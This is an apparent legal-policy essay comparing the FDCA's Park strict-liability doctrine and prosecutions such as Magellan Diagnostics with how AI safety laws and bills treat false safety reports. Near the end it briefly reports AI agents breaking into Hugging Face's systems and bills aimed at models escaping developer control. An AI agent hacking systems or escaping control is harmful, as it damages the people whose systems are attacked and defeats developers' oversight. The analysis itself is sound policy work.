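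On July 10 Magellan answered the FDA with a different study. It showed that the device's electrical readings stayed within limits at various temperatures and humidities, but it did not measure lead in blood. The FDA cleared the Ultra on August 20, unaware of the malfunction. Every number in the study it received may have been correct, but the FDA was misled because Magellan did not send the study that showed the problem.

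The fault appeared repeatedly in more tests that fall, which showed that it also affected LeadCare II. According to one internal summary, Daoust said that adding a waiting time to the instructions would require resubmitting data to the FDA. Magellan began selling the Ultra in December 2013 without telling the FDA or its customers about the fault.

A manufacturer has 30 days to report a malfunction of this kind. Magellan filed its first report on April 2, 2015, about 20 months late if the period began in June 2013. By then customers had discovered the fault by testing the same sample twice. Prosecutors also alleged that an outside consultant had told Magellan that if it did not notify the FDA, the consultant would (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Massachusetts, *Three Former Executives for Magellan Diagnostics Charged with Conspiracy*).

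An earlier report might have had more effect than the 2015 report, to which the FDA did not respond. In July 2013 the FDA had not yet cleared the Ultra, and it could have refused to do so.

Magellan waited until November 2016 to report the problem with LeadCare II. By then Meridian Bioscience had bought the company for $66 million, and Winslow had received a bonus of about $2 million and Maleknia one of about $448,000. Magellan did not file the report properly, and it did not reach the FDA until 2017.

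That year the FDA asked when Magellan had first discovered the malfunction. A company representative falsely said it was after customers complained in late 2014, according to *Magellan Diagnostics Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $42 Million*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of Massachusetts. Magellan then sent a timeline that left out its 2013 studies. The FDA eventually found that the devices could not accurately test blood from veins no matter how long users waited, and it recommended a recall in May 2017.

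### Misdemeanors for the company, felonies for its executives

Magellan pleaded guilty in June 2024 to two misdemeanors, both for shipping misbranded devices, according to HHS OIG's *Magellan Diagnostics Pleads Guilty To Criminal FDCA Charges* (2024). The first was based on the malfunction reports it had not filed on time. The second concerned a letter of November 24, 2014, in which it told Ultra customers to let the mixture stand for at least 24 hours. That advice changed the device's instructions, and Magellan had not notified the FDA in advance or reported the correction.

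The plea agreement set a fine of $21.8 million, twice the company's gain from the offenses, and a forfeiture of $10.9 million. Magellan also agreed to pay at least $9.3 million to compensate patients. Prosecutors also filed the two felony conspiracy charges but agreed to seek their dismissal if the company complied with a two-year agreement.

A grand jury indicted the three Magellan executives in April 2023 for wire fraud, conspiracy, and shipping misbranded devices with intent to defraud and mislead. In March 2025 they pleaded guilty to fewer charges. *Three Former Executives for Magellan Diagnostics Sentenced for False Statements*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of Massachusetts, lists their convictions and the sentences Judge Patti Saris imposed in October and November 2025.

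| Executive | Felony conviction | Sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Amy Winslow | Shipping misbranded devices, one count | One year of home detention, $10,000 fine |
| Hossein Maleknia | Shipping misbranded devices, two counts | Nine months of home detention, $20,000 fine |
| Reba Daoust | False statements, one count | One year of probation, the first six months in home detention, $600 fine |

Raymond (2025) reported that Winslow's count alleged intent to mislead and was based on the 2014 customer letter. In the letter, Magellan said it had "recently identified" the problem, when it had known about it for more than a year. Raymond also reported that prosecutors had agreed to drop the fraud charges and recommend a year and a day in prison.

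In June 2025 Saris questioned the plea agreements because the two sides disagreed about whether the executives had admitted fraud (Manganis, 2025, *Judge Casts Doubt On Plea Deals In Blood Test Defect Case*). She ordered a hearing on the evidence. Four days before Winslow's sentencing, the parties were still arguing about whether her misbranding plea amounted to fraud (Manganis, 2025, *Feds, Ex-Magellan CEO Still Split Over Sentencing Factors*). The defense accused prosecutors of trying to "shoehorn" in allegations they had never proved.

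The two Synthes executives who got nine months in prison had pleaded guilty only to a misdemeanor, so the grade of the offense is a poor guide to the sentence. The government also lowered its estimate of how many patients had received inaccurate results, from tens of thousands in 2023 and 2024 to thousands in 2025.

The outcome was the reverse of the Purdue case, where the company pleaded guilty to a felony and its officers to misdemeanors. Even so, Johnson, a former FDA enforcement lawyer, presents the Magellan prosecutions in *United States v. Winslow* as an application of the Park doctrine. He is right that the government pursued the company's responsible officers, but the doctrine matters most when prosecutors cannot prove what an officer knew. Here they alleged that all three executives knew of the malfunction by June 28, 2013, and the felonies in the plea deals required a guilty state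 of mind. The government could have brought much the same case even if the Supreme Court had ruled for Park.

### Ranbaxy's false statements

A case about false safety information ended very differently for Ranbaxy, an Indian manufacturer of generic drugs. In May 2013 its American subsidiary pleaded guilty to seven felonies. According to Skadden's *Ranbaxy Resolves Criminal and Civil Charges Through Record Settlement* (2013), the subsidiary admitted distributing adulterated drugs from two plants in India, failing to file required reports, and making material false statements to the FDA. Business Standard reports that three counts concerned the drugs and four concerned the false statements. The company paid $150 million in criminal fines and forfeiture and $350 million to settle civil claims (HHS OIG, *Generic Drug Manufacturer Ranbaxy Pleads Guilty and Agrees to pay $500 Million*, 2013).

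Eban (2013), in *Maker of generic Lipitor pleads guilty to selling ‘adulterated drugs’*, describes the false statements as intentional, so someone must have knowingly made them. Yet only the company pleaded guilty, and prosecutors seem not to have prosecuted any Ranbaxy executive. Perhaps they could not show which executives were responsible, or saw little point in charging people in India over conduct several years old. Distance did not always prevent a conviction, since Yabe, who lived in Japan, pleaded guilty in New Jersey.

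In theory, the Park misdemeanor should have made it easier to charge individuals. Ranbaxy admitted shipping adulterated drugs, so prosecutors needed only to identify an officer who had the authority to prevent it. The case is evidence that prosecutors may not use a strict rule even when a company admits to serious crimes.

### What prosecutors relied on

Prosecutors had evidence of knowledge in both cases where they charged individuals, although the law let them bring charges without it. Yabe admitted he knew that the law required a supplemental report. Daoust had written the "HELP" email. None of the charges against these companies and executives rested on paragraph (q)(2), which would have covered a false device report filed in good faith. Magellan's original accuracy figures come closest to an honest mistake, but the misdemeanor counts begin in December 2013, when the company started selling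 a device it already knew was faulty.

Prosecutors also had simple ways to show that information was missing or false. They could compare when a hospital's patients fell ill, or when an employee ran a test, with when the company told the FDA. To show that Magellan's 2017 timeline was false, they needed only its emails and studies from 2013. They did not have to persuade a jury that a company had underestimated a risk or chosen the wrong testing method. If the executives had gone to trial, they would have had trouble disputing the dates, though they could still have disputed their intentions.

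Some of the evidence came from people the companies did not control. European hospitals knew about the infections in the Olympus case, and laboratories noticed that Magellan's device gave two different results for the same sample. A whistleblower sued Ranbaxy. If only the executives and employees who wanted to hide a problem had been able to see it, the FDA might have learned of it much later or not at all.

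All these cases ended in guilty pleas, so no jury had to decide when a report is "misleading in any material respect" or whether an officer who files such a report despite taking care is guilty. These are also only the cases that prosecutors chose to bring. Prosecutors may have preferred cases with good evidence of knowledge because they thought it unfair to charge anyone else, or because such cases are easier to win.

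One allegation against Winslow suggests why a legislature might still choose not to require knowledge. Prosecutors said she told an employee to stop studying the LeadCare II malfunction because the company needed "plausible deniability," though they never had to prove this at trial. An executive who can be convicted only for violations she knows about has a reason to stop such a study. *Park* gives her a reason to let it finish, because she has a duty to seek out violations and ignorance is no excuse.

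## Who is prosecuted, how often, and under what policy

Prosecutors could charge far more executives under *Park* than they do. When a company ships contaminated food or a misbranded drug, at least one officer usually had the authority to prevent it, and often several did. In a 2010 warning to clients, the law firm Pillsbury noted that drug and device companies often have hundreds or thousands of employees capable of violating the FDCA every day. Most of the officers above those employees will never be charged, so an executive's risk depends on how officials choose their cases, which Frankfurter deliberately left to them in *Dotterweich*.

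### Decline and revival

Prosecutors used the doctrine extensively in the 1960s and 1970s, according to FDA Law Blog's *Will We See More Strict Liability Prosecutions?* (2009). Most of the cases about mice and birds in warehouses date from that period. Prosecutors later preferred to charge the FDCA felony and offenses in the general criminal code, and some people in the industry began to wonder whether the doctrine was dead.

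Pillsbury guessed that prosecutors had lost interest because misdemeanor penalties were low. That may be part of the reason, but the penalties were no higher in the years when prosecutors brought many of these cases.

The Purdue pleas of 2007 were an early sign of a revival. In March 2010 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, criticized the FDA's oversight of its own criminal investigators. The FDA's commissioner, Margaret Hamburg, responded in a letter to Senator Chuck Grassley that an internal committee had recommended that the agency "increase the appropriate use of misdemeanor prosecutions." The committee already existed by August 2009, so the audit probably publicized the new policy more than it caused it. The Tan Sheet's *Misdemeanor Charges Drive FDA's Park Doctrine Enforcement* (October 2010) reported that the FDA would push federal prosecutors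 harder to take such cases.

By then prosecutors had also convicted Sally Qing Miller and Stephen Miller, whose company, ChemNutra, imported wheat gluten from China. ChemNutra bought the gluten from a trading company, which had bought it from two manufacturers, one of which had illegally added melamine to boost the protein content. The Millers said they could not have known about the melamine. Prosecutors alleged that they knew the gluten was leaving China under a code that avoided a mandatory inspection. The couple pleaded guilty to strict liability misdemeanors in February 2010. Their case comes closer than most to the conviction of people who did not know what was wrong with their product, although importers who know that a shipment has skipped an inspection have some reason to test it.

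### Counting the cases

It is hard to say how many officers prosecutors have charged under the Park doctrine. The doctrine is a way of proving a misdemeanor, not a separate offense, so court records can list an executive who failed to stop a shipment and a worker who knowingly packed it under the same section. The FDA does not separate officers by what they knew either. Its staff handbook, the *Regulatory Procedures Manual*, defines a Park prosecution as any misdemeanor prosecution that the agency recommends against a responsible corporate official.

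From 2007 to 2018, at least twelve people from five companies pleaded guilty to the misdemeanor, an average of at least one a year. This count comes from a list of well-known cases, so the true number may be higher.

| Company | People convicted | Evidence against them besides their position |
|---|---|---|
| Purdue Frederick | 3 | Prosecutors believed they knew of early abuse, which they denied |
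| Synthes | 4 | The judge found that Higgins had taken part personally |
| ChemNutra | 2 | They allegedly knew the gluten had avoided inspection |
| Quality Egg | 2 | They were generally aware of positive salmonella tests in the barns |
| Olympus | 1 | He admitted knowing that the law required the missing report |

The true number is probably higher, because a guilty plea by the owner of a small firm may attract little attention outside the local court. Even specialists leave people out. For example, Pillsbury's 2010 alert cited the Purdue officers and the Millers as examples of the revival but omitted the four Synthes executives, who had pleaded guilty the year before.

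### The FDA's criteria

The FDA refers criminal cases to the Justice Department, which decides whether to bring charges. In early 2011 the FDA published the criteria it uses to choose Park cases. Staff first consider the official's position, relationship to the violation, and authority to prevent or correct it, which largely repeats the *Park* test. They do not need evidence that the official knew of the violation or took part in it, but they may take such evidence into account. The June 2021 edition of the manual then lists seven other factors:

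1. Actual or potential harm to the public. A filthy warehouse can count before anyone falls ill.
2. Whether the violation is obvious. Birds eating from bags of rice are obvious, but a heart medicine at half strength is not.
3. A pattern of illegal behavior or a failure to heed warnings. The FDA's letters to Park would count here.
4. Whether the violation is widespread. Quality Egg's was, and Dotterweich's two bottles were not.
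5. Whether the violation is serious. The FDA does not define this, and it overlaps with harm.
6. The quality of the legal and factual support for the case.
7. Whether the prosecution is a prudent use of the agency's resources.

An officer who overlooks an obvious violation or ignores a warning has probably been careless, so the criteria lead the FDA toward negligent officers. But according to the agency's manual, prosecutors can convict an official without proving "intent or even negligence," which is the reading of *Park* that Judge Gruender rejected in the DeCoster case. In December 2017 the FDA's chief counsel, Rebecca Wood, said the agency was considering whether an officer must have breached a duty before the government brings charges, according to The Rose Sheet's *FDA May Clarify When Responsibility Prompts Park Doctrine Prosecutions* (2017). The 2021 manual still does not require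 negligence.

The last two factors have little to do with the officer's conduct. Two executives with equally dirty warehouses could be treated differently because one inspector took better photographs or one FDA office was short of money.

The manual also requires a field office that wants a Park prosecution to consult the FDA center responsible for the product and to explain to the agency's criminal investigators why the prosecution would be beneficial. If the investigators decline the case, the office can still recommend prosecution, but it must disclose any weaknesses in the evidence and any reasons for leniency, such as extreme age or very poor health. The FDA normally notifies the suspect and allows a response before referring a case, unless it believes a warning might lead him to destroy evidence or flee. Outsiders presumably learn little about officers the FDA considers but decides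 not to refer.

### The 2025 executive order

In *Fighting Overcriminalization in Federal Regulations* (2025), an executive order signed on May 9, President Donald Trump complained that federal regulations ran to more than 175,000 pages and that many of them created strict liability crimes. He called such offenses "generally disfavored," a phrase from a 1978 Supreme Court decision, and told agencies to consider civil enforcement instead. He considered prosecution most appropriate for people who know what a regulation requires and choose to break it, causing or risking substantial public harm.

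Most of the order applies to what Trump called criminal regulatory offenses, which he defined as federal regulations enforceable by a criminal penalty. The FDCA's misdemeanor is in a statute, which a president cannot repeal by executive order. Trump also objected that the executive branch was both writing and executing the law, but Congress wrote the FDCA's misdemeanor.

The distinction is less clear when a violation of the statute depends on a regulation. The 30-day deadline that Magellan missed for reporting its malfunction, for example, comes from an FDA regulation. The order therefore matters more for missing reports than for mice in a warehouse. If Congress let an agency write AI reporting rules and made it a crime to break them, the agency would be expected to specify the mental state required for each element of the offense. The White House budget office would also have to review any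 strict liability rule. The order exempts the enforcement of regulations on national security or defense, which might include some rules on AI.

The order gives defendants no rights, so an officer could not use it to have a charge dismissed. The law firm Latham & Watkins (2025) thought the order's practical effects might be limited.

HHS, the FDA's parent department, published a notice on criminal referrals in June 2025, according to Reed Smith's *HHS Announces Policy on Criminal Referrals for Regulatory Violations*. President Trump had told agencies to consider the harm, the potential gain, the suspect's expertise, and any evidence that the suspect knew the conduct was unlawful when deciding whether to refer a case. The expertise factor would probably count against drug and device executives, because they are familiar with regulation.

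He had also ordered each agency to list its criminal regulatory offenses within a year, and he strongly discouraged enforcement of any offense missing from the list. HHS (2026) submitted its list one day before the deadline. Of its 26 offenses, 14 were the FDA's. Seven of the 14 were strict liability offenses, and the other seven required either a second conviction or intent to defraud or mislead. The even split suggests that the FDA listed the same seven regulations twice, once as a misdemeanor and once as a felony. HHS wrote that criminal enforcement should prioritize intentional, knowing or willful misconduct, and it promised to "evaluate alternatives" to strict liability where appropriate, but it did not commit to ending Park prosecutions.

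The order could even leave some executives worse off. According to *Executive Order on Overcriminalization* (2025), a post on the law firm McGuireWoods's blog Subject to Inquiry, prosecutors often have significant evidence of intent but agree to a misdemeanor because a trial would be risky. If they can no longer offer that compromise, they may seek more felony indictments. Companies may still be able to negotiate agreements that avoid a conviction, but prosecutors have not customarily offered these to individuals in FDCA cases.

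### A reorganized Justice Department

Meanwhile, the Justice Department was reorganizing the lawyers who brought these cases. In September 2025 it disbanded its Consumer Protection Branch, which had handled criminal FDCA work, and in December it announced a new Health and Safety Unit, according to Duane Morris' *New DOJ Health and Safety Unit Formed to Protect Consumers* (2025). About half of the branch's prosecutors helped launch the new unit, according to the law firm Cahill. Ropes & Gray's *FDA Enforcement Review* (2026) also notes workforce reductions at the FDA and the Justice Department. These reductions would probably lower the number of cases regardless of policy.

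Three days after Trump signed the order, the department's Criminal Division still included FDCA violations in a list of ten priority areas, according to Mondaq's *DOJ Announces White-Collar Enforcement Priorities And Revised Policies*. But its examples were counterfeit pills laced with fentanyl and the unlawful distribution of opioids, which have little in common with an executive overlooking a dirty warehouse.

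In 2026 the Justice Department created a National Fraud Enforcement Division under Assistant Attorney General Colin McDonald. His memorandum to staff, *The Fraud Division's Enforcement Priorities* (2026), cites an estimate that the federal government loses between $233 billion and $521 billion a year to fraud. The new division concentrates on fraud against government programs. A separate section of the Criminal Division kept FDCA-related offenses, according to Ropes & Gray's *DOJ's New National Fraud Enforcement Division Signals Where It Will Focus* (2026).

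The two divisions' work overlaps, however. On October 1, 2026, McDonald issued Directive 26-12, which includes FDCA violations among the health care fraud schemes his prosecutors should prioritize in corporate investigations. National Law Review's *DOJ Announces New Directive Centralizing Corporate Enforcement* lists ten factors that he told them to give "great weight" in charging decisions and plea negotiations. The first is whether management knew of the scheme or was involved in it. The second is whether anyone tried to conceal the fraud from government agencies or auditors, as Magellan did when it gave the FDA a false timeline. Other factors include threats to Americans' safety and conduct lasting three years or more.

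Holland & Knight's *DOJ Directive Signals FDA-Regulated Industries May Be Subject To Enhanced Scrutiny* (2026) warns that any FDCA violation may now attract attention, because McDonald did not specify which violations he meant. This seems too broad, because the directive is about fraud schemes. Fraud ordinarily requires intent, so the directive points prosecutors toward the FDCA felony. The directive also does not cover cases that local U.S. attorneys bring without the new division's supervision.

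It is unclear whether prosecutors charged any officer with the misdemeanor in 2025 or 2026. The Magellan executives pleaded guilty in March 2025, but to felonies.

### Discretion in place of law

Critics object that officials, not the law, decide which executives become criminals, as Justice Murphy complained in *Dotterweich*. When the FDA published its criteria, it said they were not binding and that staff could refer a case even if some factors were absent. FDA Law Blog's *FDA Finally Releases “Non-binding” Park Doctrine Criteria* (2011) called them "not really criteria at all" for that reason.

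Later events support the critics. In 2010 the FDA wanted more misdemeanor prosecutions, but by 2026 its parent department wanted to concentrate on deliberate misconduct. Congress had not added a knowledge requirement to the misdemeanor in that time. An executive therefore cannot tell from the statute which enforcement policy will apply at the time of an inspection.

Defenders of the doctrine can reply that officials have used their discretion to confine it to serious cases. McGuireWoods, which defends companies in these investigations, concedes that the Justice Department has not typically pursued "pure" strict liability cases against people who lacked criminal intent. The twelve convictions since 2007 mostly fit this pattern, since prosecutors in each case had at least some evidence against the officer beyond the job itself, though that evidence was weakest for the Millers. But these are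 the best-known cases, and prosecutors may have been less selective in cases that drew no publicity.

Juries could also restrain prosecutors. Hyman (2013), in *FDA Cites Park Doctrine in a Different Context*, expected juries and courts to be wary of convicting an officer on strict liability if the violation was technical or the penalty was severe. But all twelve people pleaded guilty, and an executive who fears a felony indictment may plead guilty even if he might win at trial.

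If prosecutors already look for evidence of fault before they charge anyone, perhaps Congress could require them to prove negligence and they would still win most of their cases. Prosecutors might answer that they can have evidence of fault without being able to prove it beyond a reasonable doubt, as the Purdue investigation showed. But then the strict rule mainly helps convict executives whom prosecutors suspect of something worse, and some of those suspicions will be wrong.

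## What AI laws and bills demand of developers and their executives

To convict an executive over an inaccurate AI safety report in the way *Park* allows, prosecutors would need a statute that made the inaccuracy a crime even if nobody had lied. California legislators considered a criminal penalty in 2024, but only for lying. The AI safety laws that American states and the European Union have enacted appear to fine companies. Some bills in Congress would allow prison sentences for individuals, but mostly for building or running dangerous systems, not for errors in a report.

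### The perjury clause in SB 1047

California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill by State Senator Scott Wiener, would have barred developers from releasing a large AI model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of "critical harm." Fortune (2024) reported that developers would also have had to undergo annual audits and certify their compliance to a new state office "under penalty of perjury." The chief technology officer or someone more senior would have signed the certification, much as chief executives sign off on company accounts. Chamber of Progress, an industry group, warned in *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* that perjury in California carries up to four years in prison.

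The startup investor Y Combinator organized a letter claiming that AI developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software," according to Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*. Wiener replied that good-faith mistakes are not perjury. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* supports him by explaining that a California prosecutor must prove the defendant willfully stated something was true while knowing it was false. An officer who honestly overlooked a way to misuse the model would not have committed perjury. The clause also posed little risk to ordinary engineers, because the signer would have been a senior officer.

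The crime in SB 1047 would have been making a false certification to the state. The Chamber of Progress feared that the state might investigate a developer for perjury if a criminal wrote his own malicious code and used the developer's AI model only for the email that delivered it. It compared this to prosecuting Ford because a bank robber drove a Mustang. But Ford does not certify to the state that its cars are hard to use in robberies. The email would at most have been evidence that the developer's certification was wrong.

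Critics had a better argument about what the officer had to certify. *California's proposed AI safety law puts developers at risk* pointed out that the certification had to include an analysis of "the nature and magnitude of critical harms" that a model might reasonably cause or enable. Leading researchers disagree about this, so a developer might fairly doubt that anyone could swear to such an analysis.

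California's perjury law makes this objection stronger than Wiener's reply suggests. Section 125 of the state's Penal Code treats an unqualified statement that a person does not know to be true as equivalent to one he knows to be false. An officer who flatly certified that a model could not help anyone cause a disaster might therefore have risked a perjury charge, even if he hoped it was true. He could have protected himself, and reported more accurately, by certifying only that testers had looked for such abilities, using methods he described, and had found none.

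Legislators removed the bill's perjury clause in August 2024, leaving only civil penalties. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill the next month, mainly because it singled out the largest models regardless of how people used them. We can therefore infer little from the veto about whether he would have accepted a criminal penalty for a false certification.

### State laws that fine the developer

A year later Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. It requires large frontier developers to publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks. Developers must also publish a transparency report when they release a new model, and notify the state of critical safety incidents. The law does not require an officer to certify any of this.

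*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes the thinking behind the law. Because companies hold much of the technical expertise, the state trusts them to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and gives government bodies the power to verify their claims. The law is meant to produce evidence that later legislators can use. A state that wants companies to volunteer evidence has some reason not to threaten them over honest mistakes.

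SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. A large frontier developer faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the state attorney general can seek.

The exemption covers only statements that are both honest and reasonable. Suppose a company tests its model for two afternoons, finds no serious hacking ability, and reports that the model has none. Its staff may sincerely believe this. But if competent testers would have tested longer and found the ability, the statement was probably unreasonable, and the exemption would not apply. SB 53 therefore works much like a negligence rule for false statements, even though it does not use the word "negligence". Justice Stewart wanted something close to this for officers in *Park*, but under SB 53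 the company pays and nobody gets a criminal record.

New York and Illinois have followed California. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments with legislators, takes effect on January 1, 2027. Its civil penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, according to a law firm's summary on Mondaq. Like California, Illinois defines large frontier developers as those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of learning facts that support a reasonable belief that one has occurred, or within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

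The Illinois deadline depends on what the developer has learned, as does the FDA's deadline for device makers. A company that fails to notice an incident does not miss the deadline, so the rule is lenient toward companies that monitor their systems badly, unless another duty requires better monitoring.

Illinois will also require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, starting January 1, 2028. Neither the auditor nor the developer can have a financial interest in the other. The developer must publish a high-level summary within 30 days of receiving the audit and give state officials a copy on request. Audits may do more than the penalties to expose false reports, because AI developers have no equivalent of the hospitals and laboratories that noticed problems in the Olympus and Magellan cases.

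California has since added two laws, SB 813 and AB 1405. According to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, they deal with audits and independent safety assessments, and SB 813 gives a role to the state's Government Operations Agency. Both seem to apply mainly to the outsiders who check a developer's claims. They may also create individual duties for auditors, but those duties would not make the developer's executives answerable.

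### Europe's negligence standard

The European Union's AI Act explicitly applies a negligence standard. Under Article 101, the European Commission may fine the provider of a general-purpose AI model that intentionally or negligently supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in response to a formal request. The maximum is 3 percent of the company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, far more than the American penalties.

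The AI Act also requires people with legal authority to represent the company to supply the information the Commission requests. They may use a lawyer, but the company remains fully responsible if the answer is wrong. So in a sense a person vouches for the information, but the fine under Article 101 falls on the company.

None of these enacted laws appears to make an executive liable for an inaccurate submission, with or without proof of fault. For the three state laws, the main evidence is the law firm's summary on Mondaq, which describes duties for developers and civil penalties for breaking them, but no crime and no personal certification. A summary can omit a provision, and the evidence for SB 813 and AB 1405 is thinner, so an executive's lawyer would need to check the statutes before relying on this conclusion.

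### The FRONTIER Act

Congress has not enacted a comparable law. The most detailed proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced that July. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. The bill would create three classes of developer. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations would be a frontier developer. Those who also exceed certain levels of revenue and AI spending would be large or very large developers, with additional duties.

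The bill's rules on false information vary by document. A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a model, and may not "knowingly" make an inaccurate statement or convey a false impression in it. The ban on conveying a false impression is useful because it would cover an answer like the one Magellan gave the FDA in July 2013, which was misleading even if every number in it was correct.

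As in SB 53, reasonable statements made in good faith are exempt. The exemption seems to add little here, because a company that knows its statement is inaccurate will rarely be acting in good faith, though it might cover a rounded figure or a deliberate simplification. The word "knowingly" matters much more. The company that tested for two afternoons could be liable under SB 53, but probably not under this part of the FRONTIER Act, because it did not know its statement was false.

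Very large developers would also have to hire a licensed outside evaluator, called an independent verification organization, to submit an assessment at least every six months. Within 30 days of receiving each assessment, the developer would have to send the government its own report summarizing the main findings. A material misrepresentation or omission in that report would carry a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, with each day of a continuing violation counted separately. This provision does not mention knowledge or good faith, so as written, a company could be liable for accidentally leaving out an important finding.

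The drafters may not have intended this difference, but it has some merit. The evaluator sends its full assessment directly to the government and the developer at the same time, so officials could compare the developer's summary with the original. That is much easier than deciding whether a developer's own tests were good enough. The developer could also avoid most mistakes in its summary by reading the assessment carefully.

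The third provision requires a large developer to register by filing a statement that identifies the company, its offices, its principal owners and its contact people, details that are easy for a company to get right. False information in the statement carries a penalty of $10,000 a day, again whether or not the developer knew it was false.

| Law or bill | Document | Who vouches for it | Who is liable | Mental state | Maximum penalty |
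|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, early version (never enacted) | Certification of compliance | Chief technology officer or a more senior officer | The signer | Willful and knowing falsehood | 4 years in prison |
| SB 53, California | Published statements about catastrophic risk | No officer | Large developer | None stated, but honest and reasonable statements are exempt | $1 million per violation |
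| Article 101, EU AI Act | Answers to formal requests | The company's legal representatives | Provider | Intent or negligence | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Transparency report | No officer | Developer | Knowledge | $1 million per violation per day |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Report after an outside assessment | No officer | Very large developer | None stated | $1 million per violation per day |
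| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Registration statement | No officer | Large developer | None stated | $10,000 per day |

Under the FRONTIER Act, auditors and evaluators would have to sign certifications, but the executives who control the model would not. The lead auditor must certify the results of the annual compliance audit. The evaluator's lead partner must make the broadest statement about the model's safety, certifying that each assessment is accurate and omits nothing material. That is hard to certify about a frontier model, but the bill limits the evaluator's liability. It prohibits only knowing misrepresentations by evaluators, and it protects them from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless a victim can prove willful misconduct that caused death or serious injury.

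The general false-statements felony, 18 U.S.C. 1001, would probably cover an executive's lie in a report to the Commerce Department, independently of the FRONTIER Act. Prosecutors would have to prove that the executive knew the statement was false.

The annual audit must describe how the developer has designated and empowered the senior staff responsible for its safety framework. If Congress later adopted a rule like *Park*'s, prosecutors could use that description as evidence of who had the authority to prevent a violation. In the FDCA cases, they often had to infer that authority from bylaws, titles and testimony.

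The bill does allow prison in one situation. The secretary of commerce could suspend a developer's work on a model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk," at first for up to 45 days and then by renewable orders of up to 90 days. Anyone who willfully violated such an order, or willfully directed someone else to, could face up to ten years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million per violation. Because the crime requires willfulness, it would cover a chief executive who told engineers to keep training the model, but not one who merely failed to notice that they were still training it.

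Finally, the bill would stop states from imposing new obligations on developers for transparency, audits and incident reports about catastrophic risk. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the kind of laws the bill is aimed at. If the bill displaced SB 53's rule on false statements, a developer that carelessly published a false transparency report could be better off in California than it is now.

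### The White House Accord and Anthropic's draft

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee them. Trump called the accord "morally binding," but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. Senator Richard Blumenthal objected that companies could simply choose to stop being morally bound (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*). The executives who signed the accord face no legal penalty if their companies ignore it.

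Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has shared a draft federal bill with members of Congress. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that covered developers would have to test their models for serious risks, publish safety plans and reports, and notify the Commerce Department of major incidents. Registered outside evaluators would review each developer and report certain imminent risks within 72 hours. The government could block a model only by persuading a federal judge in Washington that the model posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control.

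Baker Botts does not describe any penalty for an individual officer or any requirement that an officer certify the reports. The draft is private and at an early stage, so its terms could change. Like the FRONTIER Act, the draft would override some state laws on disclosure and incident reporting.

### Bills that could put executives in prison

Other members of Congress want criminal liability for individuals. On October 1, 2026, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act. AI agents are systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. That July, a group of OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) explains the legal gap the bill tries to close. American hacking laws generally require intentional or knowing conduct,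 which is hard to prove against a company that did not know what its agent was doing.

According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, operators of AI agents could be liable under the bill if they knowingly ran an agent that recklessly caused hacking damage. Developers could be criminally and civilly liable if they failed to put reasonable safeguards in place for an agent that they knew, or had reason to know, was capable of hacking.

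"Had reason to know" is close to negligence, so a developer might commit a crime without realizing what its agent could do. The version Hawley proposed a few days before the announcement was narrower. It would let prosecutors charge companies that know their agents are capable of criminal conduct, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*. A company that had never tested its agent for hacking ability could probably avoid criminal liability under the earlier version, but it might not under the later one.

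It is less clear which people at a company the bill would reach. Murphy said that it would force the heads of big AI companies "to develop responsibly or face prison time," but the published description refers to "developers," which could mean only the companies. *Dotterweich* raised the same question about the word "person" in the FDCA. If Hawley and Murphy want the law to allow prison for chief executives, they would do better to say so in the bill.

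The bill would not punish anyone for an inaccurate safety report, but reports could become important evidence under it. A developer that had published test results showing strong hacking ability could hardly deny knowing about that ability, and a false or missing report might suggest that the developer was hiding something.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced on September 23, 2026, would permanently prohibit the development of systems that could escape human control, and would require government authorization for other advanced models. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that company decision-makers who recklessly violated it could face up to 20 years in prison. Global News' *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up* compares this penalty to the existing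 ones for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

That is twenty times the maximum prison term for a first FDCA misdemeanor, but prosecutors would have to prove recklessness. Like the FDCA, the bill reserves its longest terms for people with a guilty mind.

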